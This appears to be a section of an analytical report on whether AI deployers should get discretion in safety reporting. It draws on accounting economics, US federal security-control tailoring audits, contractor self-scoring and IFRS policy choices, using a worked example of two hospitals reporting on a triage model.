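Economists who study accounting have analysed discretion for decades, though they usually judge it by total welfare rather than by how well reports rank companies. In *Discretion vs Uniformity* (1995), Dye and Verrecchia consider a manager who reports a company's expenses for the current period. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, describe the two regimes they compare. Under the uniform regime, the report gives an average value whatever the manager has learned. Under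 the discretionary regime, the manager chooses the figure within limits that random audits enforce.

The company's manager has a conflict of interest with the current shareholders, who also have one with the people who may buy their shares. Dye and Verrecchia find that more discretion eases the conflict between the manager and the current shareholders. But they also show that when the conflict with buyers is present too, and the company measures the rest of its earnings with error, more discretion can make matters worse in some cases.

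A hospital's board is roughly like the current shareholders, while insurers and patients are closer to the buyers. The same discretion could therefore make a report more useful to the board and less useful to everyone else, so a board's satisfaction with its tailored reports is poor evidence that outsiders can rely on them.

Dye and Verrecchia also identify two conditions, either of which is enough to make more discretion beneficial. One is that the public can see the manager's contract. A reader who knows what a manager gains from a low figure can correct for shading. The other is that the company measures everything except expenses without error. They conclude that judging accounting rules one at a time is risky. By analogy, freedom in counting missed patients may do little harm if a hospital's figures on deaths, transfers and patient numbers are reliable, and much more if they are not.

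### Crude rules are cheaper to check

Economists generally prefer taxing harmful conduct to banning it, because a tax lets the most valuable activity continue. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer explain why governments often impose bans and limits anyway. One of their examples is a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which an inspector can enforce by driving past to see whether the shop is open. If Sunday sales were taxed instead, the shop could record them as Saturday's, and the inspector would have to go through its books to prove it.

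In their model, enforcers act only if catching an offender is worth the cost. Suppose proving an offence costs $1,000 and finding an unpaid tax costs another $2,000, while anyone can see for free that a shop is open despite a ban. If an enforcer gains $4,000 from a conviction, the tax works and is the better policy. If the gain is $2,000, enforcers uphold the ban but don't investigate the tax, and if it is $500, they enforce neither.

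A prescribed method of reporting resembles the ban, since a journalist or a rival hospital can easily see whether a hospital published the required figure. To judge whether a hospital's own method was fair, they would need its records. This supports the model's result that weak checks favour uniformity, but only up to a point. When checks are weak enough, uniform rules fail too, and the model leaves this out because a represents only honest misfit, which does not depend on enforcement. Crude rules also encourage evasion. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that when Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed abroad anyway through elaborate swap contracts. A hospital under a uniform rule could delay a transfer to intensive care until the day's limit had passed.

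Schantl and Wagenhofer study a case closer to AI reporting. An entrepreneur seeking investment must classify a project as good or bad, depending on whether its chance of success passes a benchmark. A rules-based standard sets one benchmark for all projects, while a principles-based standard sets a different one for each type of project. Tailored benchmarks lead to better investment, but they cost more to enforce because the investigator must first identify the project's type. When penalties are low, tailoring cannot work. When they are somewhat higher, the single benchmark may still be better because it deters false claims more strongly. Tailoring is clearly better only when penalties are high.

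They warn that if investigators sometimes make mistakes, very high penalties do harm because they also fall on entrepreneurs who complied. Strong checks therefore require accurate investigation as well as large fines, and investigating AI risk accurately is hard.

Other models give similar results. *A positive theory of flexibility in accounting standards* (Dye and Sridhar, 2008) compares rigid and flexible standards, and Schantl and Wagenhofer summarise its result as favouring flexibility when manipulation is expensive. Gao, Sapra and Xue find that the best standard leaves more to judgement as enforcement improves.

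### Shading depends on what a low figure is worth

The simple model treats c as a fixed number, but deployers will shade more when a low figure earns them more. Colliard (2015) analyses this for banks in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its own capital, and a larger part when the loans are risky. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, allow a bank to estimate that risk with its own models. A lower estimate lets it lend more with the same capital.

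In Colliard's model, the bank knows which risk model is right and the supervisor does not. The bank can report a more optimistic one, but it then has to persuade the supervisor and may make worse decisions with a wrong model. It understates its risk until the drawbacks of hiding a little more would equal the benefit. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem, to distinguish it from honest modelling mistakes.

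If the supervisor cannot punish banks afterwards, it does best to make capital requirements depend less on reported risk. Suppose it would require 4% capital from the safest bank and 8% from the riskiest if it knew their true risk. It might instead require 5% and 7%, which halves what the riskiest bank gains by passing itself off as the safest. The safest bank then holds too much capital and the riskiest too little.

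This implies that deployers should have less discretion when more depends on their AI reports, unless the checks also become stronger. If nobody acts on the hospitals' figures, c may be low and the best level of discretion 0.8. If insurers then start giving large discounts for low figures, c could rise to 4 and the best level would fall to 0.2, even though the framework and the hospitals hadn't changed.

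Colliard also finds that a simple floor is a poor substitute for making requirements less sensitive. A minimum capital ratio constrains the safest banks, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Higher rates make lending more profitable for riskier banks that the floor does not constrain, and these banks shade more so they can lend more. This argument relies on banks competing for the same borrowers, so it may not carry over to hospitals. It also assumes that the problem is shading, and Colliard accepts that a floor could help against honest modelling errors, which banks surely make too.

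Penalties can work better. If a bank has to pay when it reported low risk and its losses turn out high, it will want to report low risk only if it believes the report. But this fails when an optimistic and a cautious model give similar estimates for ordinary years and differ only on disasters, because by the time losses show which model was right, the bank has failed and can't pay. Colliard's example is Dexia, a bank that reported good capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation. The same limit would apply to AI. A regulator can check a hospital's reported rate of missed patients against its records every month and fine it for understating the rate, but it can't do this for a failure that might happen once in twenty years. Discretion over how to estimate rare disasters is therefore harder to police.

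Colliard's model predicts that banks with safer loans, rather than riskier ones, have more reason to understate their risk, because extra lending is worth more to them. In a simulation without a floor, the safest banks all report the most optimistic risk model available, so their reports can't be used to rank them. A study of German banks fits Colliard's prediction, but one of American syndicated loans found the opposite.

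The published version of the paper (Colliard, 2019) lets supervisors audit banks' models. Audits discourage shading but cost money, so it can be better to make requirements less sensitive to reported risk, which reduces the number of audits needed. A national supervisor whose aims differ from those of international authorities may tolerate biased models. The strength of checks therefore depends partly on whether the checker wants accurate figures. For example, a health ministry that promoted a triage model might make little effort to find patients the model missed.

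### Too many honest methods

Discretion can also hurt comparison when no company slants its reports. In *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization* (2025), Hu and Wu assume that companies want investors to be as well informed as possible. Each company has a local method that measures its business more precisely than any other, but investors must divide their limited attention among all the methods in use. A common method is less precise for most companies, but investors can understand it better because they can focus on it.

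Hu and Wu find that a common method is best only when investors have a moderate amount of attention. Investors with very little attention cannot learn enough about any method to make up for the precision lost by using a common one, while those with plenty can master all the local methods. Companies will not always agree on a common method even when it would be best. When attention is fairly plentiful, a company can gain by switching back to its own method, while some of the harm falls on the others. Hu and Wu see a case for making the common method compulsory in that range.

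If this is right, c depends on the reader as well as the reports. An insurer with a team of actuaries can learn how each of thirty hospitals counts its missed patients and adjust for the differences, which a patient comparing the same figures cannot do. The same level of discretion could then be past the point where comparison collapses for patients but well short of it for insurers.

Readers' decisions may also depend on each other. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Versus Discretionary Regimes in Reporting Information with Unverifiable Precision*, show that uniform reporting can be better for society when outsiders cannot verify how precise each report is and each investor gains more from acting when others act too. Buyers of AI systems might similarly gain more from choosing a system that others choose, if a popular system attracts better support and more people who know how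 to use it.

### What the model leaves out

The model measures only how often hospitals are ranked correctly. If freedom to choose safeguards led every hospital to miss a third fewer patients, patients would be better off even if they could no longer tell which hospital was safest. Better safeguards might also make ranking harder. Suppose tailoring brought hospitals closer to the same low rate, so that the variance of true risk fell from 1 to 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.25, the share of correctly ranked pairs would fall from 85% to 75%, although a wrong choice would also matter less. A regulator can avoid part of this conflict by letting hospitals choose their safeguards but requiring them all to use the same measure. The model cannot represent that option because it treats discretion over safeguards and measures as a single quantity.

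It also assumes that every hospital reports, so it misses the bias that arises when hospitals with bad figures find reasons to leave the framework.

The harder problem is that nobody knows a or c for any AI framework. Estimating either would require a trusted count at a sample of hospitals, for example by tracing every low-scored patient to whichever hospital later admitted them. Comparing that count with the uniform figure would give an estimate of a, and comparing it with the hospitals' own figures would give an estimate of c.

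Asking several people to assess the same thing takes fewer resources and captures part of c. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Most disagreements arose where a document described a safeguard but no separate evidence showed that it was in place. The assessors shared a scoring guide, so organisations that each wrote their own would presumably differ more.

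Such differences can be systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health, and one expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. That expert gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that another expert scored 4. If the two experts worked for different hospitals, the gap between their standards would look like a gap between the hospitals, and rating thousands more responses would not shrink it.

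Studies like these measure differences of judgement and provide little evidence about shading. To detect shading, Colliard suggests checking whether reported risk changes with incentives, since honest mistakes should not. If hospitals' reported rates fell soon after insurers introduced a discount, while transfers to intensive care stayed the same, shading would be the most likely explanation.

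## What does the tailoring of security controls show?

Organisations have tailored computer security for much longer than they have tailored AI safeguards. Since the mid-2000s, US federal agencies have adapted a common list of security controls to each of their systems, and auditors have often checked the results. These audits show at which steps errors arise and give some clues about whether those errors were honest mistakes, but they don't measure the two kinds of error in the model.

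### How an impact rating sets the starting list

Under FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard, an agency first rates how much harm would follow if somebody read a system's data without permission (a loss of confidentiality), altered the data (a loss of integrity) or stopped the system from working (a loss of availability). Each of the three gets a rating of low, moderate or high. In TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019), an audit by the inspector general of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm.

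The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) justifies this rule by noting that one kind of failure usually leads to another.

The rating then determines which of NIST's three baselines applies. Cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts 149 controls and enhancements (extensions that strengthen a control) in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. Rating a system moderate instead of high therefore removes 83 controls and enhancements before any tailoring.

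NIST built the baselines on the assumption that a typical system has several users, is connected to a network and stores data for days or weeks, and that its owner has the staff and money to run the controls. NIST concedes that small organisations may not have these resources. The baselines also leave out some threats, such as malicious insiders.

### What an agency may change

After choosing a baseline, the agency tailors it in five main ways:

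1. It designates common controls, which one part of the organisation runs for many systems. A hospital with a central login service need not build another for its triage software.
2. It applies scoping considerations to drop controls that don't suit the system, such as rules on wireless networks for a system without one.
3. It selects compensating controls where it cannot use a baseline control but still needs the protection. An office with too few staff to divide sensitive duties between people might audit their work more often.
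4. It sets parameter values, which fill in blanks that NIST left in the text of a control.
5. It adds controls for threats that the baseline does not cover.

NIST limits these choices. An agency may consider cost, but it may not drop a control that applicable law or policy requires. If only one of the three ratings put a system in a higher baseline, the agency may relax some of the controls that serve the other two. NIST lists the eligible controls, of which 39 serve only availability, 10 only confidentiality and 7 only integrity.

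In the system's security plan, the agency must also account for every baseline control and give a reason for each one it drops, much as an organisation does in its statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001. Officials inside the agency approve the plan.

### One control in two plans

NIST lets any organisation use its baselines, so suppose Alder and Birch apply them to the computers that run their triage model. Alder rates its system high because an intruder who altered the scores could kill a patient, while Birch rates its own moderate because a nurse reviews every score.

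myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists the control on failed logins in all three baselines, so both hospitals start with it. The control requires a system to act after a certain number of wrong passwords in a row, but each hospital chooses that number and how long a lock lasts. Alder locks an account for 30 minutes after 5 wrong attempts, and Birch locks it for 5 minutes after 10 attempts.

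Birch also exempts the terminals in its resuscitation room, because a doctor who mistypes a password there could lose minutes while treating a dying patient. NIST accepts that a control may be inappropriate where it would endanger people. To compensate, Birch puts the terminals behind a door that opens only with a staff badge. Alder makes no exemption but adds a control that erases a tablet after repeated wrong passwords.

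| Part of the plan | Alder | Birch | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact rating | High | Moderate | The ratings, but not how strictly each hospital judged |
| Values for the lock | 5 attempts, 30 minutes | 10 attempts, 5 minutes | Up to 240 guesses a day against 2,880 |
| Compensating control | None | Badge-controlled door | That Birch departed from the baseline, but not whether the door protects as well |
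| Added control | Tablets erase themselves | None | That Alder added something, but not how much risk it removes |

The reader can work out the guesses per day because both hospitals filled in the same blanks. Birch's door and Alder's lock have no common scale. To compare them, the reader would have to find out how often staff prop the door open, and the plan would probably not mention that.

### Honest choices can still conflict

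Agencies also fill in these blanks differently when they have no reason to make themselves look good. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied four agencies that set security requirements for states receiving their sensitive data: the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Social Security Administration, and the agency that runs Medicare. In *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), GAO found that these requirements often had conflicting parameters, including the number of failed logins that should lock an account.

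StateScoop reported that between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements conflicted with those of another agency in the group. Social Security had the highest share, with 48 out of 61.

The agencies' disagreement looks honest. They were writing rules for the states, not reporting on themselves, so a lenient value would not have made any of them look safer. Nextgov's *Auditors Call on OMB to Ensure Agencies Coordinate on State Cybersecurity Requirements* (2020) reports that the agencies gave "legitimate reasons" for the differences. But a state could pass one agency's assessment and fail another's with the same security.

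The percentages probably overstate the problem, because they show how many requirements conflict but not by how much. If one agency allows three failed logins and another allows five, a state can satisfy both by allowing three. Still, none of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with other agencies. They largely agreed to look for ways to coordinate, except for the IRS, which insisted on control over its own requirements.

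### A community can agree on one tailored set

Organisations with similar needs can tailor the baseline once as a group, instead of each tailoring it alone. NIST calls the result an overlay. It can specify the controls, their enhancements and the parameter values, and any community can write one.

Hospitals could agree on an overlay for emergency departments that sets one login limit and allows badge-controlled doors in resuscitation rooms. Birch would then no longer need its own exemption, and other hospitals could use such doors on the same terms. In the model's terms, an overlay reduces the misfit of a uniform rule without adding the noise that comes from each hospital choosing its own method.

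How well this works depends on who belongs to the community. An overlay for all hospitals might fit Alder better than Birch, while one for small rural hospitals would fit Birch but make Birch harder to compare with Alder. The members may also settle on what they all already do, which would make their plans comparable without making anyone safer.

NIST is developing overlays for AI, but the project is behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, it instead circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments on its structure, level of detail and first selection of controls (NIST, 2026).

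As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists no public draft of any overlay. The project took that name in October, after the September executive order that introduced the term. It plans to cover five cases:

- generative AI assistants
- predictive AI
- single AI agents
- groups of AI agents
- security controls for AI developers

The triage model would come under predictive AI. A finished overlay would help a buyer compare how well Alder and Birch protect the model from intruders. It would not help much in comparing missed patients, because the project covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a model can miss a seriously ill patient even when all three are intact.

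The overlays will also be optional. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. Unless a regulator or a large buyer makes an overlay binding, readers will learn little more from a hospital's claim to use it than from a claim to follow NIST's AI framework.

### Why agencies re-examine approved cloud services

The US government has something close to a binding overlay for cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, a provider goes through one assessment against a common baseline, and agencies can reuse the result. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists baselines of 156, 323 and 410 controls, slightly more than NIST's. The low baseline keeps all 149 of NIST's controls and adds 7.

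By 2024, agencies had reused authorisations hundreds of times across more than 300 services, according to *M-24-15 Section I. Background*, part of a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, agencies averaged no more than about three reuses per service.

Agencies had some reason to reassess a service that another agency had approved. Each agency must still issue its own authorisation before using a service, so its officials take responsibility for a risk that someone else assessed, perhaps with less sensitive data in mind. Agencies also could not be sure that a service still matched its old approval. GAO found that FedRAMP's guidance on requirements and responsibilities was not always clear and that its process for monitoring controls was limited.

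Distrust of particular reviewers may also have played a part. OMB told agencies that their policies should not treat authorisations from certain routes or sponsors as unacceptable, which suggests that some agencies had done so.

The government's answer is a "presumption of adequacy". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that an agency must presume the documents behind an active authorisation are adequate if its own use has the same or a lower impact level. FedRAMP's May preview of its 2026 rules forbids agencies to add security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" (FedRAMP, 2026). An agency that asks a provider for extra information must tell FedRAMP. Agencies therefore keep some discretion, but FedRAMP can see how often they ask for more.

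Even a reliable authorisation covers only part of the risk, because the agency using the system also has duties. GAO audited 15 cloud systems at the departments of the Treasury, Labor, Homeland Security and Agriculture, all of which had held a FedRAMP authorisation at some point, FedScoop reports. Only four fully met the programme's requirements, according to SC Media. The sample is too small to estimate a government-wide rate, but it shows that a shared approval can hide large differences between users.

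### When every rating is too low

A shared baseline makes plans comparable only if organisations rate similar systems alike. That condition can fail badly, as it did at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's air traffic arm had until recently never rated any of its information systems as high-impact, even though many of them provide services that flight safety depends on. An earlier report by the inspector general had raised concerns that the FAA rated every air traffic control system as moderate.

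In August 2017, the FAA told managers that it was raising the ratings of 61 systems to high. Many of the systems' owners appealed, and 50 of the 61 were rated high after the appeals, according to the security news site HSToday. It seems that most of the old ratings were too low but a few of the corrections went too far.

None of the air traffic systems were in the high category. Random mistakes would probably have put at least a few there, so the error was toward lower ratings. The owners also had a motive to rate their systems too low, because a high rating brings more controls and expense. But this doesn't prove strategic under-reporting, since a shared misreading of the standard would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't settle the question because much of the audit report is redacted for security reasons.

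The new ratings also made the FAA's record look worse. A later audit of 45 high-impact systems found that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of their 16,245 required controls, or 11.3%, according to HSToday. That is about 41 per system. MeriTalk adds that 38 of the 45 systems lacked updated documentation for high-baseline controls. FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* reports that the FAA blamed funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations.

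A missing control that appears only in the high baseline would not have counted as a gap under the old ratings. Suppose Birch implements all 287 items in the moderate baseline, while Alder implements 333 of the 370 in the high baseline. Birch can report 100% and Alder only 90%, although Alder has implemented 46 more items.

Other audits found errors that look more like neglect. The Tennessee Valley Authority's inspector general found 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems with no rating. Staff blamed a backlog. Leaving a system unrated is at least different from claiming that it is safe.

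The auditors also reviewed 37 rating documents and confirmed that TVA had revisited 32 of the systems within three years, as NIST advises. Staff had postponed reviewing three of the other five because they were already rated low. This makes sense if the ratings are right, but it means that mistakenly low ratings take the longest to correct.

At the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), some system owners used incomplete rating forms and others used no form at all. NARA's Office of Inspector General warned that wrong ratings could lead the agency to protect systems too little or waste money protecting them too much. Such carelessness could push ratings up or down, so it would add noise to a comparison without necessarily making every system look safer.

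### Contractors who score themselves

Companies that work for the US Department of Defense (DoD) have a stronger motive to make their security look good, since their scores can affect whether they win contracts. They score themselves against another NIST list, SP 800-171. A contractor starts with the maximum of 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it doesn't meet. Some requirements are worth several points, so the score can fall below zero.

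The Department of Defense's assessment method (DoD, 2020) assigns a confidence level of "Low" to a contractor's own score because the contractor generated it. Government assessors can review the same company in more depth, which raises the confidence level to medium or high.

The gap between the two kinds of score can be large. MORSE Corp claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, and it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). A few close judgements are unlikely to explain a difference of 246 points, but its size alone can't show whether the company knew its score was wrong.

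One case also doesn't show what contractors usually do. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* states that self-reported scores are higher than audited ones in most cases, but its example is the same settlement, and it provides no sample. SaltyCloud also sells compliance software, so it benefits if contractors worry about their scores.

A fair test would send outside assessors to a random sample of contractors soon after they had scored themselves. Finding that most self-reported scores were too high would not prove dishonesty, because a company that misunderstands a requirement may well assume it complies. Colliard's test for shading would be more informative, because it would check whether self-reported scores exceeded the assessors' scores by more when a contract depended on the result.

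MeriTalk (2026) reports that among 302 contractors, the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of those with a score who were very or extremely confident in its accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have fixed real weaknesses while preparing for outside assessments and discovered in the process how unreliable their scores were. Alternatively, some may have raised their scores faster than their security improved. The available survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

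DoD is moving towards outside checks for some contractors through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose first phase began on 10 November 2025. According to the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance, companies at Level 1 and some at Level 2 can still assess themselves, and a contractor's security claims now carry the same legal weight as its claims about cost. CMMC combines two remedies from the economic models by improving detection for some contractors and penalising false reports by the rest. However, penalties will do little if nobody checks the companies that assess themselves.

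### A different control, but only after a test

The payment card industry has stricter conditions for replacing a control. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It requires them to lock an account after at most 10 failed logins, for at least 30 minutes or until the user confirms their identity. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, most requirements have also had a stated objective. The lockout requirement's objective is to stop an attacker from guessing a password through repeated attempts.

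Under the standard's "customised approach", a business may meet the objective with a control of its own. It has to document the control, analyse the risk in writing, test that the control works and keep the evidence. An assessor then designs and carries out tests for that control. A business that reports through a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use the customised approach.

If Birch applied this standard to its logins, its five-minute lock would fail the prescribed rule. The rule allows about 480 guesses a day and Birch's lock allows 2,880, so Birch would have to show why its lock was just as safe, perhaps because its passwords were much longer. Under the federal system, Birch's own managers could approve the shorter lock.

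The payment card rule therefore allows the most discretion where somebody can check it, which is also the recommendation that follows from the model. But assessors may differ in how strictly they judge an unusual control, and they mark each requirement as a pass or a fail. If both hospitals passed, a patient would know that each had met the objective but not whose systems were harder to break into.

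## What happens when firms choose their own accounting methods?

Every company reports its profit in money, so researchers can measure how much a choice of accounting method changes the reported profit, and whether a reader could reverse the change. Two hospitals' security plans have no such common unit, so a reader can't say how much protection a badge-controlled door adds.

Companies have two main kinds of discretion. With an open option, the rules permit two or more methods and the company states which one it used. With an estimate, the rules specify what to measure but the company must use its judgement, and readers see little more than the resulting number. *International Variations in IFRS Adoption and Practice* (Nobes, 2011) lists examples of both in the IASB's accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). In 2010 these rules contained 17 open options, including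 for the cost of inventory and the value of buildings. Estimates were much more common, and Nobes thinks any interesting accounting topic needs them.

### An open option: what did the wheelchairs cost?

Suppose two wholesalers each buy 100 wheelchairs at $200, then another 100 at $280. Each sells 100 that year for $400 apiece. One uses "first in, first out", which assumes that the oldest stock is sold first, so it records a cost of $200 for each wheelchair sold. The other uses the weighted average cost, $240. IFRS allow both methods.

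| | First in, first out | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, first year | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the wheelchairs sold | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Profit, first year | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit, second year, if the rest sell at the same price | $12,000 | $16,000 |

The second wholesaler's first-year profit is 20% lower, although the two did the same business. Over two years both earn $32,000, so the method affects only the timing of the profit. When prices are rising, a reader who knows the methods can tell which one gives the lower first-year profit. But to adjust for the difference, the reader also needs the purchase prices, which a wholesaler has good reason to keep from its competitors.

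Other accounting choices vary in how easily a reader can adjust for them. Companies could count interest payments as an operating cost, which lowered their operating cash flow, or as a financing cost, which did not. In 2005/6 the British telecoms company Cable & Wireless chose financing and reported an operating cash flow of £56 million. It had paid £61 million in interest, so a reader who noticed both numbers could work out that the other choice would have made the operating figure negative.

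A company that owned half of a joint venture could add half of the venture's sales, assets and debts to its own, line by line, or use the equity method, which shows the stake as a single figure. Nobes lists this among the differences that readers cannot adjust for.

### An estimate: how risky is the loan?

Depreciation works more like an estimate than an open option, and Nobes lists it among the estimates. A company with a $100,000 machine charges $20,000 in the first year if it spreads the cost evenly over five years, or $40,000 if it charges 40% of the remaining value each year. But the method is supposed to reflect how the company uses up the machine, so choosing it requires a judgement about wear, as does choosing five years.

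Even less of the judgement is visible in accounting for bad loans. Under the IFRS 9 standard, a bank sets money aside for the losses it expects. For a healthy loan, it considers only the chance of a default in the next 12 months. Once the loan's credit risk has risen significantly, the bank must consider the chance of a default at any time in the loan's life. A payment 30 days late triggers this change, but before that the bank largely decides what counts as significant. Nobes calls such vague criteria "covert options".

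Euro-area banks set aside 1.0% of an average loan against losses before classifying it as significantly riskier, and 3.8% in the quarter after, according to Behn and Couaillier's *Same same but different*. Suppose two banks have each lent $1 billion to the same companies, have set aside 1%, and are about to report a profit of $20 million when the economy weakens. The first bank decides that a fifth of its loans have become significantly riskier, so it raises the provision on those $200 million from $2 million to $7.6 million, and its profit falls to $14.4 million. The second bank sees no significant change in risk and still reports $20 million.

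Readers may learn that the first bank moved more of its loans, but they can't tell whether it has worse borrowers or stricter staff. Separating the two requires data on individual loans. Behn and Couaillier used about 30 million quarterly observations from the euro area's credit register, covering 1,721 banks between 2018 and 2022, to compare what different banks set aside for the same borrower in the same quarter.

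Banks with more capital above their legal requirements set aside more for losses. When this spare capital was one standard deviation (5.76 percentage points) higher, these provisions were about 0.48 percentage points higher, against an average of 4.3%. On a $1 billion portfolio, that would be $4.8 million. Behn and Couaillier interpret this as banks providing for as much loss as they can afford.

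As borrowers approached default, the banks with more spare capital increased their provisions by more than other banks did. This happened under IFRS 9 but not under older national rules, which leave less to judgement, so the extra discretion probably mattered. If the only cause were that cautious managers hold more capital and make larger provisions, the same difference should have appeared under both sets of rules.

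### Old national habits under common rules

In its 1995 accounts, the drug company Glaxo had net assets of £91 million under British rules and £8.2 billion under American ones. International standards were meant to end such differences. From 2005, most large listed companies in Australia, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom had to follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). In *International differences in IFRS policy choice*, Kvaal and Nobes (2010) examined what the leading companies in these five markets did on 16 issues where the standards allowed a choice. They found that companies had continued their country's earlier practices wherever IFRS allowed it.

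Nobes gives figures for 232 of these companies in their first year:

| Share of companies choosing the method, 2005/6 | Australia | UK | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment property at current value, not cost | 43% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average only, for stock | 59% | 29% | 71% | 58% | 88% |
| Joint ventures line by line | 5% | 22% | 31% | 81% | 85% |

Britain's old rules required companies to report investment property at its current value, while the old rules in Germany, France and Spain required them to report it at cost. When companies in all four countries became free to choose, no German, French or Spanish company chose current value. Nobes tested 13 such accounting choices and found statistically significant differences between countries on every one.

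Keeping the old accounting method saves a company money on data, training and audits. It also keeps the company's reports comparable from year to year, which helps readers who follow that one company, but it can make them less comparable with foreign competitors' reports.

The habits also persisted after the transition. Over the next three years, non-financial companies averaged from 0.30 changes in Australia to 1.25 in Spain across the 13 choices. Nobes could find no economic justification for the national differences that remained.

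A larger study had similar results. In *The qualitative characteristics of financial information, and managers’ accounting decisions*, Nobes and Stadler (2015) collected 40,895 accounting choices that 514 large companies made between 2005 and 2011, and found only 434 changes of method. The companies gave a reason for 147 of these changes, often that the new method was more relevant or more comparable, but Nobes and Stadler accept that these may not be the real reasons.

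### Is it only habit?

*The influence of country, industry, and topic factors on IFRS policy choice* (Stadler and Nobes, 2014) tested three explanations for the accounting choices of the largest companies in ten jurisdictions. Country had the greatest influence overall, though industry and topic mattered for some choices. *The Use of Accounting Policy Options*, which covers 416 companies in 17 European countries, also found that country seemed to matter most, although none of the factors it tested was always significant.

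Stadler and Nobes found that a company's country had a particularly strong influence on its choice of accounting method when the choice did not affect an important number. When more was at stake, companies seem to have given more weight to what benefited them. Treating interest paid as a financing cost rather than an operating cost makes operating cash flow look higher. The 24 British companies that did this had paid interest worth 20.3% of their operating cash flow on average, compared with 15.6% at those that treated it as an operating cost. So companies with more to gain from the financing treatment were more likely to use it.

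A company makes an actuarial loss when its assumptions about its pension scheme turn out to be too optimistic. Companies could deduct the whole loss from profit at once, spread most of it over several years, or keep it out of profit. Volkswagen kept out €1.2 billion in 2005, when its pre-tax profit was €1.7 billion. Over the next three years, continental companies moved towards keeping these losses out of profit, as most British companies already did. Apart from changes prompted by new rules, most changes of method in those years concerned these losses. Companies gave up their usual methods when a change protected their profits, and in this case self-interest made their accounts more comparable because the same option suited nearly all of them.

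National differences affect reported profit as well as presentation. *Explaining Accounting Policy Practices Under IFRS* (2016) added up the effects of open and covert choices on income in thirteen European countries. National institutions explained the differences better than company characteristics, and the structure of capital markets and the link between accounts and tax were especially important. For example, German tax law restricts some ways of valuing inventory, so a German company may use a weighted average for its tax accounts and carry it over into its accounts for investors without thinking much about them.

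The same work found that enforcement mattered less than these other institutions. This makes sense because a company that picks a permitted method has broken no rule, so heavier fines give it no reason to pick a different one.

AI deployers will probably bring their own reporting habits. Birch's nurses may have filled in incident forms for twenty years before the triage model arrived, while Alder's safety team may always have tracked admissions to intensive care. Each hospital would keep using the method it knew. Neither would be acting dishonestly, but comparing their reports would still put the hospitals in the wrong order. In the model, habit adds to c just as uneven shading does, but penalties for false reports don't reduce habit's contribution.

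Habit adds noise to comparisons across firms, but firms with the same habits can still be compared with each other. Two German companies that both report property at cost, for example, are easy to compare. Similarly, hospitals that belong to the same chain, or that hired the same consultant, might produce reports that are comparable with each other but misleading when compared with those of other hospitals.

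### Do options or estimates do more damage?

There is weaker evidence that national habits shape accountants' estimates than that they shape firms' choice of options. In one survey, German and British accountants judged identical cases that called for interpretation or estimates under IFRS. Their answers varied considerably, but there was only some evidence of national differences. Much of the variation was therefore probably between individuals, and a reader could not allow for that by checking where a company is based.

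This is worse for readers than a clear national pattern would have been. Someone comparing property companies can guess that a British one uses current value and a German one uses cost, and can confirm it in the notes to the accounts. But readers have no such clue to how cautious someone was when estimating a loss.

Accountants from different countries interpret certain words differently. IFRS often make an accounting treatment depend on whether something is "probable". *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* tested such words on American accountants and two groups of German speakers, one reading in German and the other in English. The three groups interpreted the words differently, and language and culture explained more of the difference than translation did.

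Translation can still make accounts harder to compare. One standard requires farmers to record certain government grants as income once they become "receivable". Nobes found that the Norwegian version uses "received", which could be many years later. A Norwegian fish farm and a Scottish one could each follow their own text exactly and report identical grants in different years.

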